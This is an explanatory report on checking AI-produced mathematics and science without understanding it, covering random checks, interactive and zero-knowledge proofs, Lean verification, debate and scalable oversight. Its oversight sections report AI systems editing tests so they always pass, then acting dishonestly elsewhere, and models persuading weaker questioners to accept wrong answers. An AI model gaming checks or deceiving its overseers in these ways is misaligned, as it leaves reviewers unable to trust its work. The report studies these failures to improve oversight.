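# Can people check AI-produced science without understanding it? What the answer means for debate and scalable oversight

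## What is the difference between checking a result and understanding it?

Checking, or verifying, a scientific result means getting good grounds, by any method, to believe it is correct. Understanding a result means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and notice when it would fail. For most of the history of science, the people who produced a result could usually explain it, so checking and understanding came together. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs and other findings that pass strict checks before anyone can explain them, so it matters how much people can check without understanding.

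A factorisation from 1903 shows the two apart. The number 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, belongs to a family that had occupied mathematicians since Marin Mersenne published claims about it in 1644. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in New York, Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University showed that

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Anyone can check Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 by multiplying them by hand, but the multiplication doesn't show how to find them. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, started from a table of quadratic remainders, the remainders that perfect squares leave on division by the number in question. Each entry in the table rules out about half of the possible factors. Cole sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers this way and found no factors. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, x² − y²,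 because that equals (x − y)(x + y) and yields the factors at once. In this form each suitable remainder ruled out about three quarters of the candidates, and the search ended at x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. Cole told a colleague in 1911 that the work had taken "three years of Sundays", according to the Mathematical Association of America.

Someone who multiplies Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 has checked the equation as well as anyone could, but has learned nothing that would help them factor 2^71 − 1. Reading Cole's paper may not help much. In the annotated commentary *How Cole factored 2^67 − 1 in 1903*, the blogger shreevatsa calls the paper "perfectly clear only if you already know what is being explained" and points out that Cole doesn't explain how he built his table.

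### Four things a checker may not understand

Whether people can check AI-produced science without understanding it depends on what they don't understand: the statement of the result, the argument for it, the concepts the argument uses, or the AI system that produced the result.

A person checking a proof with a computer must understand the statement being proved, but not the whole proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) bases its case for proof assistants on this point. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, in which people or AI systems write a proof so that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a short statement and a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. If the proof is written in Lean, the computer checks it, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean's language, matches what mathematicians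 mean by it. That requires understanding the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, which is far less than the whole proof. But a mistake in any of these is serious, and Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

A Lean proof can greatly reduce how much a person has to read to check a result. In August 2026 OpenAI published AI proofs for ten long-open problems. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, noted that a reader checking the translation into Lean had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But people still have to read those statements. In October OpenAI released solutions to several hundred more problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched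 the original problems.

A checker can often skip the argument itself if there is an easier check, such as multiplying Cole's factors. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, warns that there often isn't one. It says that overseeing an AI takes less skill than doing the work where a bounded check exists, but that elsewhere "verification collapses back into full competence". It counts research-level argument among the tasks with no bounded check. That now looks too pessimistic for mathematics, given how many of the October results came with Lean proofs, but it seems about right for a model of an economy or the interpretation of an experiment.

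A person who has not seen an argument can read it, but if they lack its concepts, they may still be unable to judge it. *Ascertaining Learning* gives the example of a student who can state the epsilon–delta definition of a limit but cannot use it, and who may therefore struggle to validate an AI-generated argument that relies on it. This report uses "concept gap" to mean that an argument depends on concepts its judge does not have. A concept gap does not affect a proof assistant, which applies fixed rules to each step, but it stops a person who is trying to follow the steps. If the statement being proved also uses the unfamiliar concept, the person cannot even say what the proof proves.

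In real cases, it is hard to tell why a reader can't understand a paper. In a passage reposted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI's model had solved in October. He tried to read the paper and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Either a concept gap or bad writing could explain his reaction.

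Of the things a checker might understand, the system that produced the result usually matters least. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the phrase "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a user checks a claim's consequences, or a derivation that supports it, without seeing the model's internal state. They have good reason to set aside the model's own explanation of its answer, which may not describe how it reached that answer. After the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or the procedure behind the proofs. That is a fair complaint about judging whether the ability extends beyond mathematics, but it has little bearing on whether a given proof is right. The system matters more when the result is about the system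 itself, such as a claim that a model is safe to release, because nobody can understand that claim without knowing something about the system.

### Three grounds for accepting a result

A person who accepts a result may have followed the argument, tested the result or its consequences, or trusted a process or a person. The history of 2^67 − 1 has examples of all three. A reader who works through Cole's search follows the argument, and one who multiplies the factors tests the result. Before 1903, people who believed the number was composite mostly had to trust Édouard Lucas, who had announced that his calculations indicated it was. His method could show that a number was composite without producing any factors, so a reader who didn't repeat the calculation had to take his word. Cole also relied on Lucas's announcement when he decided to look for factors. In the same announcement, Lucas reported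 the same result for 2^89 − 1, which is actually prime.

Scientists accept most of what they know on trust. Most physicists could not work out all the theory behind their instruments, and few users of statistical software would do its calculations on paper. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider both examples as objections to their view that science must aim at human understanding. They answer that when scientists trust a human expert, someone in the community still understands the work, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When no human understands an AI's output, there is no such person to question.

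This seems right about what the community loses, but the loss does not make the trust misplaced. Heidari and Mohseni allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, even if it falls short of understanding as many philosophers define it. In practice, it is difficult to establish that a process is reliable, and having a person sign off at the end does not establish it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, treats human oversight as one more check "whose reliability must itself be established". Otherwise, it warns, a person can approve an unvalidated result and make it look as if a human had verified it.

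*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) goes further and calls approval of AI-written output without comprehension meaningless. That is too strong as a general rule, because someone who has multiplied Cole's factors can approve them with full confidence without knowing how he found them. The claim does hold for a reviewer who skims a thousand lines of AI-written code, follows none of them, runs no tests and signs off. That reviewer has no independent reason to approve the code, and anyone who relies on the approval is trusting the AI, probably without realising it.

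### Using checks to supervise AI

Scalable oversight refers to methods people use, usually with AI help, to supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that does a whole research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many small decisions, and a reader may not be able to detect a bad one from the text. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse only the most surprising. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the whole project directly.

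Debate, which goes back to 2018 work by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, is one of the main proposals for such cases. Two AI systems argue over a claim, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. In the social science example, one system defends the paper and the other looks for flaws. Each can challenge a specific weak point in the other's case, then a weak point in the reply, until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge to answer. The judge does not need to read the whole argument, because the opposing system wins by finding the part that fails.

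People use checks on AI work for two purposes, and a check that is good enough for one can be dangerous for the other. The first, which Zhang and colleagues study, is to decide whether to accept one answer from a model that is no longer changing. The second is to supply a reward when developers train a model. The model produces many outputs, the check scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more common. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding desired behaviour in systems whose conduct people may be unable to judge efficiently.

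Suppose a program accepts any two whole numbers whose product is 2^67 − 1. It would then accept 1 × 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. No mathematician in 1903 would have offered that answer, so the program would work well for checking Cole's. But it would be a flawed reward for training a model to factor numbers. A model that tries 1 × the number itself once in training gets the full reward, and further training then favours doing that over the harder task of searching for real factors.

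Actual training runs go wrong in much the same way. Li and colleagues report that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured software-engineering environments, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. In some cases the models then acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This affects even someone who only wants to accept or reject a single answer, if developers trained the model against similar reviewers.

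### Results that arrive before their explanations

In mathematics, checking began to outpace explanation during 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. For the ten results in August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers, in 372 groups, in October. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired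 fourteen others. Leech and colleagues regard such corrections as normal for frontier mathematics.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in the October papers "if and when" they understood them. Two separate obstacles to that understanding are volume and the concept gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* expects volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything beyond expert understanding. Hundreds of papers in one day would be too many for their readers even if every paper were easy. More reviewers would help with volume, but not with a concept gap if none of them had the concept.

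Many oversight methods assume that a person can follow at least part of the reasoning. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, the dispute narrows to one final sub-claim, which a human judge evaluates directly. Mathematicians can replace this judge with a proof assistant when they have a formal proof. AI safety researchers mostly cannot, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that AI-generated solutions may involve arguments humans cannot evaluate. Debate can break such an argument into smaller claims, but the one the judge evaluates may still depend on a concept the judge does not understand.

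## How can a weak checker be convinced of something it could not work out?

Cole's claim is easy to check because his factors are short and easy to multiply. Many true claims have no short evidence like that, or have evidence too long to read. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have found ways to check such claims by asking random questions. The checker can't be completely certain of the result, but it can make the chance of error as small as needed.

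### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Scientific software often multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose someone supplies three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that AB = C. The schoolbook way to check is to multiply A by B, which takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n = 1000. Faster methods exist, but lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe them as "very involved", with large hidden overheads.

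In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

1. Pick a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two columns A(Br) and Cr agree, and reject if they differ.

A correct C always passes. Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a single column three times. Each of these products takes n² multiplications, so a round takes about three million when n = 1000.

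A small case shows how the test catches a mistake. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
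| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The same holds at any size. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. A wrong C passes only if every row of Dr is zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing the k-th from 0 to 1 changes row j of Dr by exactly that nonzero entry, so at most one of the two values makes that row zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

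Each round uses a fresh r, so the chance that a wrong C passes k rounds is at most 1/2^k. Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications and bring that chance below one in a million. The University of Washington's *CSE525* course notes describe this as an exponential gain in correctness for a linear increase in running time.

The limit of 1/2 holds for every wrong C, whether one entry is wrong or all million are, and whether the mistake was accidental or deliberate. By contrast, an error rate measured on a sample of past answers may no longer hold once developers train a model against the check. The limit does require that whoever produced C could not predict r. In the small example, someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could have put any numbers in the second column without affecting the check.

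### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' checker needs no further help once it has C. For harder problems, the checker has to question whoever made the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined this kind of exchange in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier sends questions, reads the answers, and accepts or rejects. The verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

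An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts only with small probability, whatever the prover does. The formal definition requires both error probabilities to shrink faster than 1/n^k for every k as the input length n grows. The verifier has to trust only "the randomness of its own coin tosses", as Goldwasser and colleagues put it, and does not need to trust the prover or know how it works.

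The best-known example is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can just hand over the relabelling. Nobody knows a comparably short piece of evidence that works for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave a way to prove it by conversation:

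1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph it came from.
3. The verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has, and will be right half the time. The chance of it guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the graphs differ, without showing where they differ.

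An early example from Goldwasser and colleagues works the same way, with the quadratic remainders that Cole used. The prover claims that no square leaves the remainder y when divided by x. The verifier takes either a random square or a random square times y, sends its remainder on division by x, and asks the prover which of the two it came from. If the claim is false, the two kinds of remainder look alike.

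Goldreich and colleagues note that if the verifier tosses no coins, interactive proofs can establish nothing that an ordinary written proof could not. This is because a prover who can predict every question can write out the whole conversation in advance. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of true claims, but nobody has to show that a false claim is false, so a rejection may only mean that the prover was not capable enough.

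*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that a polynomial-time verifier can use interactive proofs to check exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that this goes far beyond anything the verifier could work out alone. According to Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22*, some results from 1987 had suggested that interactive proofs might be little more powerful than written ones. Two weeks of work in December 1989 overturned that view.

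Shamir's theorem assumes an all-powerful prover, which current AI systems are not. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as provers on 100 true claims, each with a program as the verifier and a time limit. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the verifier to accept 62 of the 100 on average, and 21 of the 40 that took several rounds of questions. In eight of those 40, it found a correct method but still failed, for reasons including mistakes in following the protocol. Because every claim was true, these results measure only completeness. Soundness comes from the mathematics of the protocols, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in eight million.

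A probabilistically checkable proof needs no conversation between prover and verifier. The prover rewrites a formal proof in a longer, highly redundant form, and the verifier reads a few places in it at random. If an ordinary 1,000-line proof has one bad line, someone who reads 20 random lines has only about a 2% chance of finding it. The redundant form spreads any error so widely that a few random places will probably expose it, and in the strongest versions the number of places does not grow with the length of the proof. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, quote a 1991 remark that one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" by such methods. But the original proof or computation must already be in a formal language, so the method can't check forty pages of argument in English.

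### Convincing someone while explaining nothing

In the graph example, the verifier learns very little about why the claim is true. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a verifier could learn nothing beyond the truth of the claim, and called a proof with this property zero-knowledge. By their definition, the verifier can efficiently compute after the conversation only what it could have efficiently computed before it if someone it trusted had told it that the claim was true.

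Goldreich and colleagues give a zero-knowledge proof that two graphs are isomorphic. The prover knows a relabelling that turns one graph into the other and wants to keep it secret.

1. The prover shuffles the labels of one of the graphs at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for the relabelling that turns either the first graph or the second into H.
3. The prover supplies it, and the verifier checks it.

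A prover who knows the secret can answer either request. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, H can match only one of them, so the prover has at least a one-half chance of failing each round. The verifier learns nothing about the secret, because it could have written the whole record of the conversation itself. It could choose the request first, shuffle the matching graph to make H, and then write the steps in the usual order. A record that anyone can fake can't contain the secret, and it wouldn't convince a third person either. The verifier is convinced because the prover had to commit to H before the coin landed.

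This works for far more than graphs. Goldreich and colleagues showed that if secure encryption is possible, every claim that has a short, checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. This includes mathematical theorems with formal proofs of manageable length. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) described how a mathematician could give others overwhelming evidence of having a proof without showing them any of it. So, at least in principle, people can be convinced that a theorem is true without learning anything about why. Mathematicians have started to do something milder in practice. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, they now use a proof in Lean to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it.

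In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a research result. Its researchers had designed quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) that could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than previously thought necessary. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) reports that one design needs fewer than 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations. To avoid helping attackers, Google kept the circuits secret and published a proof that others could check.

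The result seems to have been right. About two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar costs, which he had worked out from the group's earlier papers. But Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, mentions that Keegan Ryan had found bugs in the public proof code, since fixed, that let it accept invalid circuits. Even when a protocol is mathematically sound, a program meant to implement it may not be. Gidney, who found the cheaper circuits, also thinks the secrecy was of little use, partly because knowing that a solution exists can sometimes help others find it.

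### When the verifier is a person

All these guarantees assume a verifier that carries out every step correctly. People misread tables and make arithmetic mistakes, especially when they are tired. Zhang and colleagues work out what happens to the guarantees when a fallible person questions an AI.

In each round of their model the person asks something, the AI answers, and the person carries out a check on the answer. Three numbers describe the round:

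- q is an upper limit on the chance that the check, correctly carried out, passes a false claim. In Freivalds' test it is 1/2.
- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI defending a true claim gives an adequate answer.

A false claim fails whenever the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the falsehood, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). So it passes with probability at most

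q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This formula makes the pessimistic assumption that every botched check lets the claim through.

Before starting, the person chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. They keep a running score for the evidence, starting at 1 and multiplying by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They accept the claim if the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05, and reject it if a check fails or the rounds run out first.

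The first of the two main theorems is about soundness:

Pr(accept a false claim) ≤ δ, whatever the AI does.

If a claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so the average score never rises above its starting value of 1. The score therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far.

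The theorem about completeness says that if K passed checks are enough to reach 1/δ, and the person has time for K rounds, then

Pr(accept a true claim) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. For 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, with an AI that always answers adequately, the formulas give:

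| Chance of carrying out each check correctly | Limit on the chance that a wrong product passes | Chance of 20 checks without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 in a million | 100% |
| 99% | 1.2 in a million | 82% |
| 95% | 2.5 in a million | 36% |
| 90% | 6.4 in a million | 12% |

Human error hardly raises the chance of accepting a wrong product, but it can greatly raise the chance of rejecting a correct one. It is therefore better to run no more checks than the decision needs. At 99% reliability and δ = 0.05, five rounds are enough, and a correct product is accepted at least 95% of the time. Most people would redo a failed calculation before rejecting anything. That seems sensible, but the theorems don't cover it, and a second attempt also gives a false claim another chance to be accepted.

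Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example with 20-by-20 matrices, a person who does the full multiplication accepts a wrong product with probability up to 6.2%, compared with up to 3.3% for a person who runs five rounds of Freivalds' test. These figures depend on invented values for how mentally demanding each task is. If full multiplication is half as demanding as they assume, it meets the same targets.

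Small checks are much less useful when an error is confined to one place. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser checking an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, one of which might be that no speaker is in two rooms at once. A randomly chosen requirement might expose a single conflict only one time in a hundred. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time and wants at most a 5% chance of missing the conflict (δ = 0.05), the schedule has to pass 332 random checks. It would be quicker to go through all 100 requirements once. A reviewer who spot-checks a long AI-written paper is in a worse position than the organiser, because nobody has a complete list of what must be true for the paper to be right.

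Follow-up questions about whatever looks suspicious may well find the error, but on their own they provide no guaranteed evidence unless someone can show how often such questions expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing them with random questions. Every passed check of either kind then adds to the score, but the credit for each is based only on the chance that a random question comes up and exposes the error. If a fifth of the organiser's questions are random, that credit is so small that the schedule has to pass 1,663 checks, counting both kinds. In debate, by contrast, a second AI has the job of finding the requirement that fails.

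The human error rate is also hard to determine. The value of c has to hold against any AI, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. An average success rate from an experiment with volunteers would not show that it does.

### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another, usually weaker, questioned it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its answers. When Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had not changed, the answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. A pair of OpenAI models showed a similar gap, while the gap for a pair of Google models was small and may have been chance. When the experimenters told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases,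 or 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model, though the difference between those two rates could easily be chance.

On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance was no longer a useful sign that an answer was right. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to question the parts that mattered. The stronger pairing of GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same questions, accepting 74% of right initial answers and 37% of wrong ones.

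No people took part, so these results don't measure how reliable people would be. They don't test the theorems either, because the questioning model had no prescribed checks to carry out, kept no score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. The results do show that a sceptical conversation is not automatically a check, since an answer can survive one either because it is right or because the questioner never found the weak point.

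### Which scientific claims qualify

The guarantees apply only if the claim is definitely true or false, the verifier understands what the claim states, and there are checks with a known chance of exposing it if it is false. Matrix products, factorisations, theorems with formal proofs, and claims that a particular program produces a particular output all meet these conditions. Google's claim about its circuits also meets them for someone who knows what the circuits are supposed to compute, but anyone else who runs the proof code learns only that a check passed, not what it established.

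Many claims in empirical science, such as the claim that a drug lowers the risk of stroke, are clearly stated and either true or false, but have no suitable check. A reviewer can confirm that the reported average follows from the trial data, but no random question has a known chance of revealing that the trial enrolled the wrong patients. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparing a claim with its source has a similar limit, because the source may be wrong. Their guarantees also exclude contested judgements, which may have no definite truth value, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Many claims about the safety of an AI system are claims about its behaviour on every possible input.

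A paper usually contains several kinds of claims. In the social science project that Li and colleagues describe, a reader could check every reported statistic against the data with very little chance of error. But the reader couldn't tell from the data and statistics alone whether the AI agent picked its subgroups after seeing which ones looked surprising.

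## What does a machine-checked proof establish when nobody has read it?

Freivalds' test works only for matrix products, but a proof assistant can check any theorem once someone has written the proof in the assistant's language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check uses no randomness, so it has no built-in chance of error. In practice it misleads people only if the checking program has a bug or the theorem it checked is not the one they had in mind. Both possibilities mattered a great deal in November 2026, when the only evidence for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was that computers accepted it.

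### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, a proof is an expression that combines definitions and theorems Lean has already accepted. Suppose the library contains a theorem T, that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. To use T, an author has to supply a number, a proof that it is prime, and a proof that it is greater than 2. If p is a proof that 7 is prime and q is a proof that 7 > 2, then the expression

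T 7 p q

is a proof that 7 is odd. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether each step is valid, confirms that T takes these three ingredients, that p and q prove the right facts, and that the result matches the formal statement. If p proved that 5 is prime, the kernel would reject the expression. Neither the kernel nor the person running it needs to know why primes greater than 2 are odd.

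If someone traces T back through the theorems behind it, they eventually reach axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose a member from any collection that isn't empty.
- When objects are sorted into classes by some relation, related objects go into the same class.

Anyone can use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list shows whether the author has assumed the conclusion as an axiom or left a step unfinished.

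Everything outside the kernel, including the AI that wrote the proof, can be unreliable without making the check unreliable. But the kernel is also software and can have bugs. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean's developers therefore recommend exporting important proofs and running them through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that no two share a bug.

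### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Until recently, people mostly used proof assistants on proofs that mathematicians had already written and read. Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* lists the formalisations of the four-colour theorem in 2004 and the odd order theorem in 2013 among the milestones, and adds that mathematicians reacted very little.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment attracted more interest, partly because one of the theorem's authors had small doubts about the proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, which was central to their new approach to analysis. He suspected that nobody else had dared to go through the details. Johan Commelin led a team that wrote the proof in Lean and had checked the part that worried Scholze by mid-2021 and the full theorem by July 2022.

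The team began formalising the proof before they had mastered it. Scholze wrote in a June 2021 progress report that Commelin could see only one or two steps ahead while working on the central argument. That was enough, because Lean always showed him exactly what he still had to prove. During the project, Scholze also came to understand why his own argument needed to leave the real numbers for a less familiar number system. He realised that this move replaced a non-convex problem with a convex one.

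So people can verify an argument they only partly understand. But Scholze and Clausen had devised this argument and could answer questions about it, and the team had to work through every step to write it in Lean. When Claude writes the Lean code, no person has to devise the argument, answer questions about it, or work through its steps.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the function is the sum

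ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the zeta function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the other zeros all have real part exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple estimate.

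Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic as a mathematician, found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. It also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files, containing about 17 million lines of code, and included no paper explaining the proof. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading the Lean code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

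Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
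4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the results OpenAI released in October, although he had no reason to expect failures. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had come with Lean code. But of the 290 results that did, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw it alongside the paper could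 easily have assumed that it did.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers answered all four questions within about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified the result and gave these reasons:

- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
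- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent programs had compared Mathlib's statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof. The export is inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. The release's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, nanoda, written independently of Lean's kernel, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) on which those theorems depend.

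Andrew Sutherland at MIT exported the whole proof as a single file of about 62 gigabytes. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), nanoda checked it in 28 minutes and a newer program, con-leche, in just over three. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition it uses. By the next day both programs had accepted it.

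Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. That would be a concern if nobody else had checked the proof, but many other people had compiled it, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat their work. Few published theorems have been checked so thoroughly for correctness, since journals usually rely on one or two referees who don't verify every line.

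### Understanding the proof afterwards

On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. All three had Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects how well people could follow each argument. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time. It had a paper people could read. Next came a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its general strategy was clear, but Tao thought the paper needed more work to become a properly written proof. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

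Readers soon worked out the outline of the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides it into three stages:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict that limit, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to its right, so every nontrivial zero must be on the line.

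A mathematics student could follow the third stage, and the methods of the second are well understood, but the first is difficult. For sums up to x, it uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. When x is a million, each chain has about a thousand lifts.

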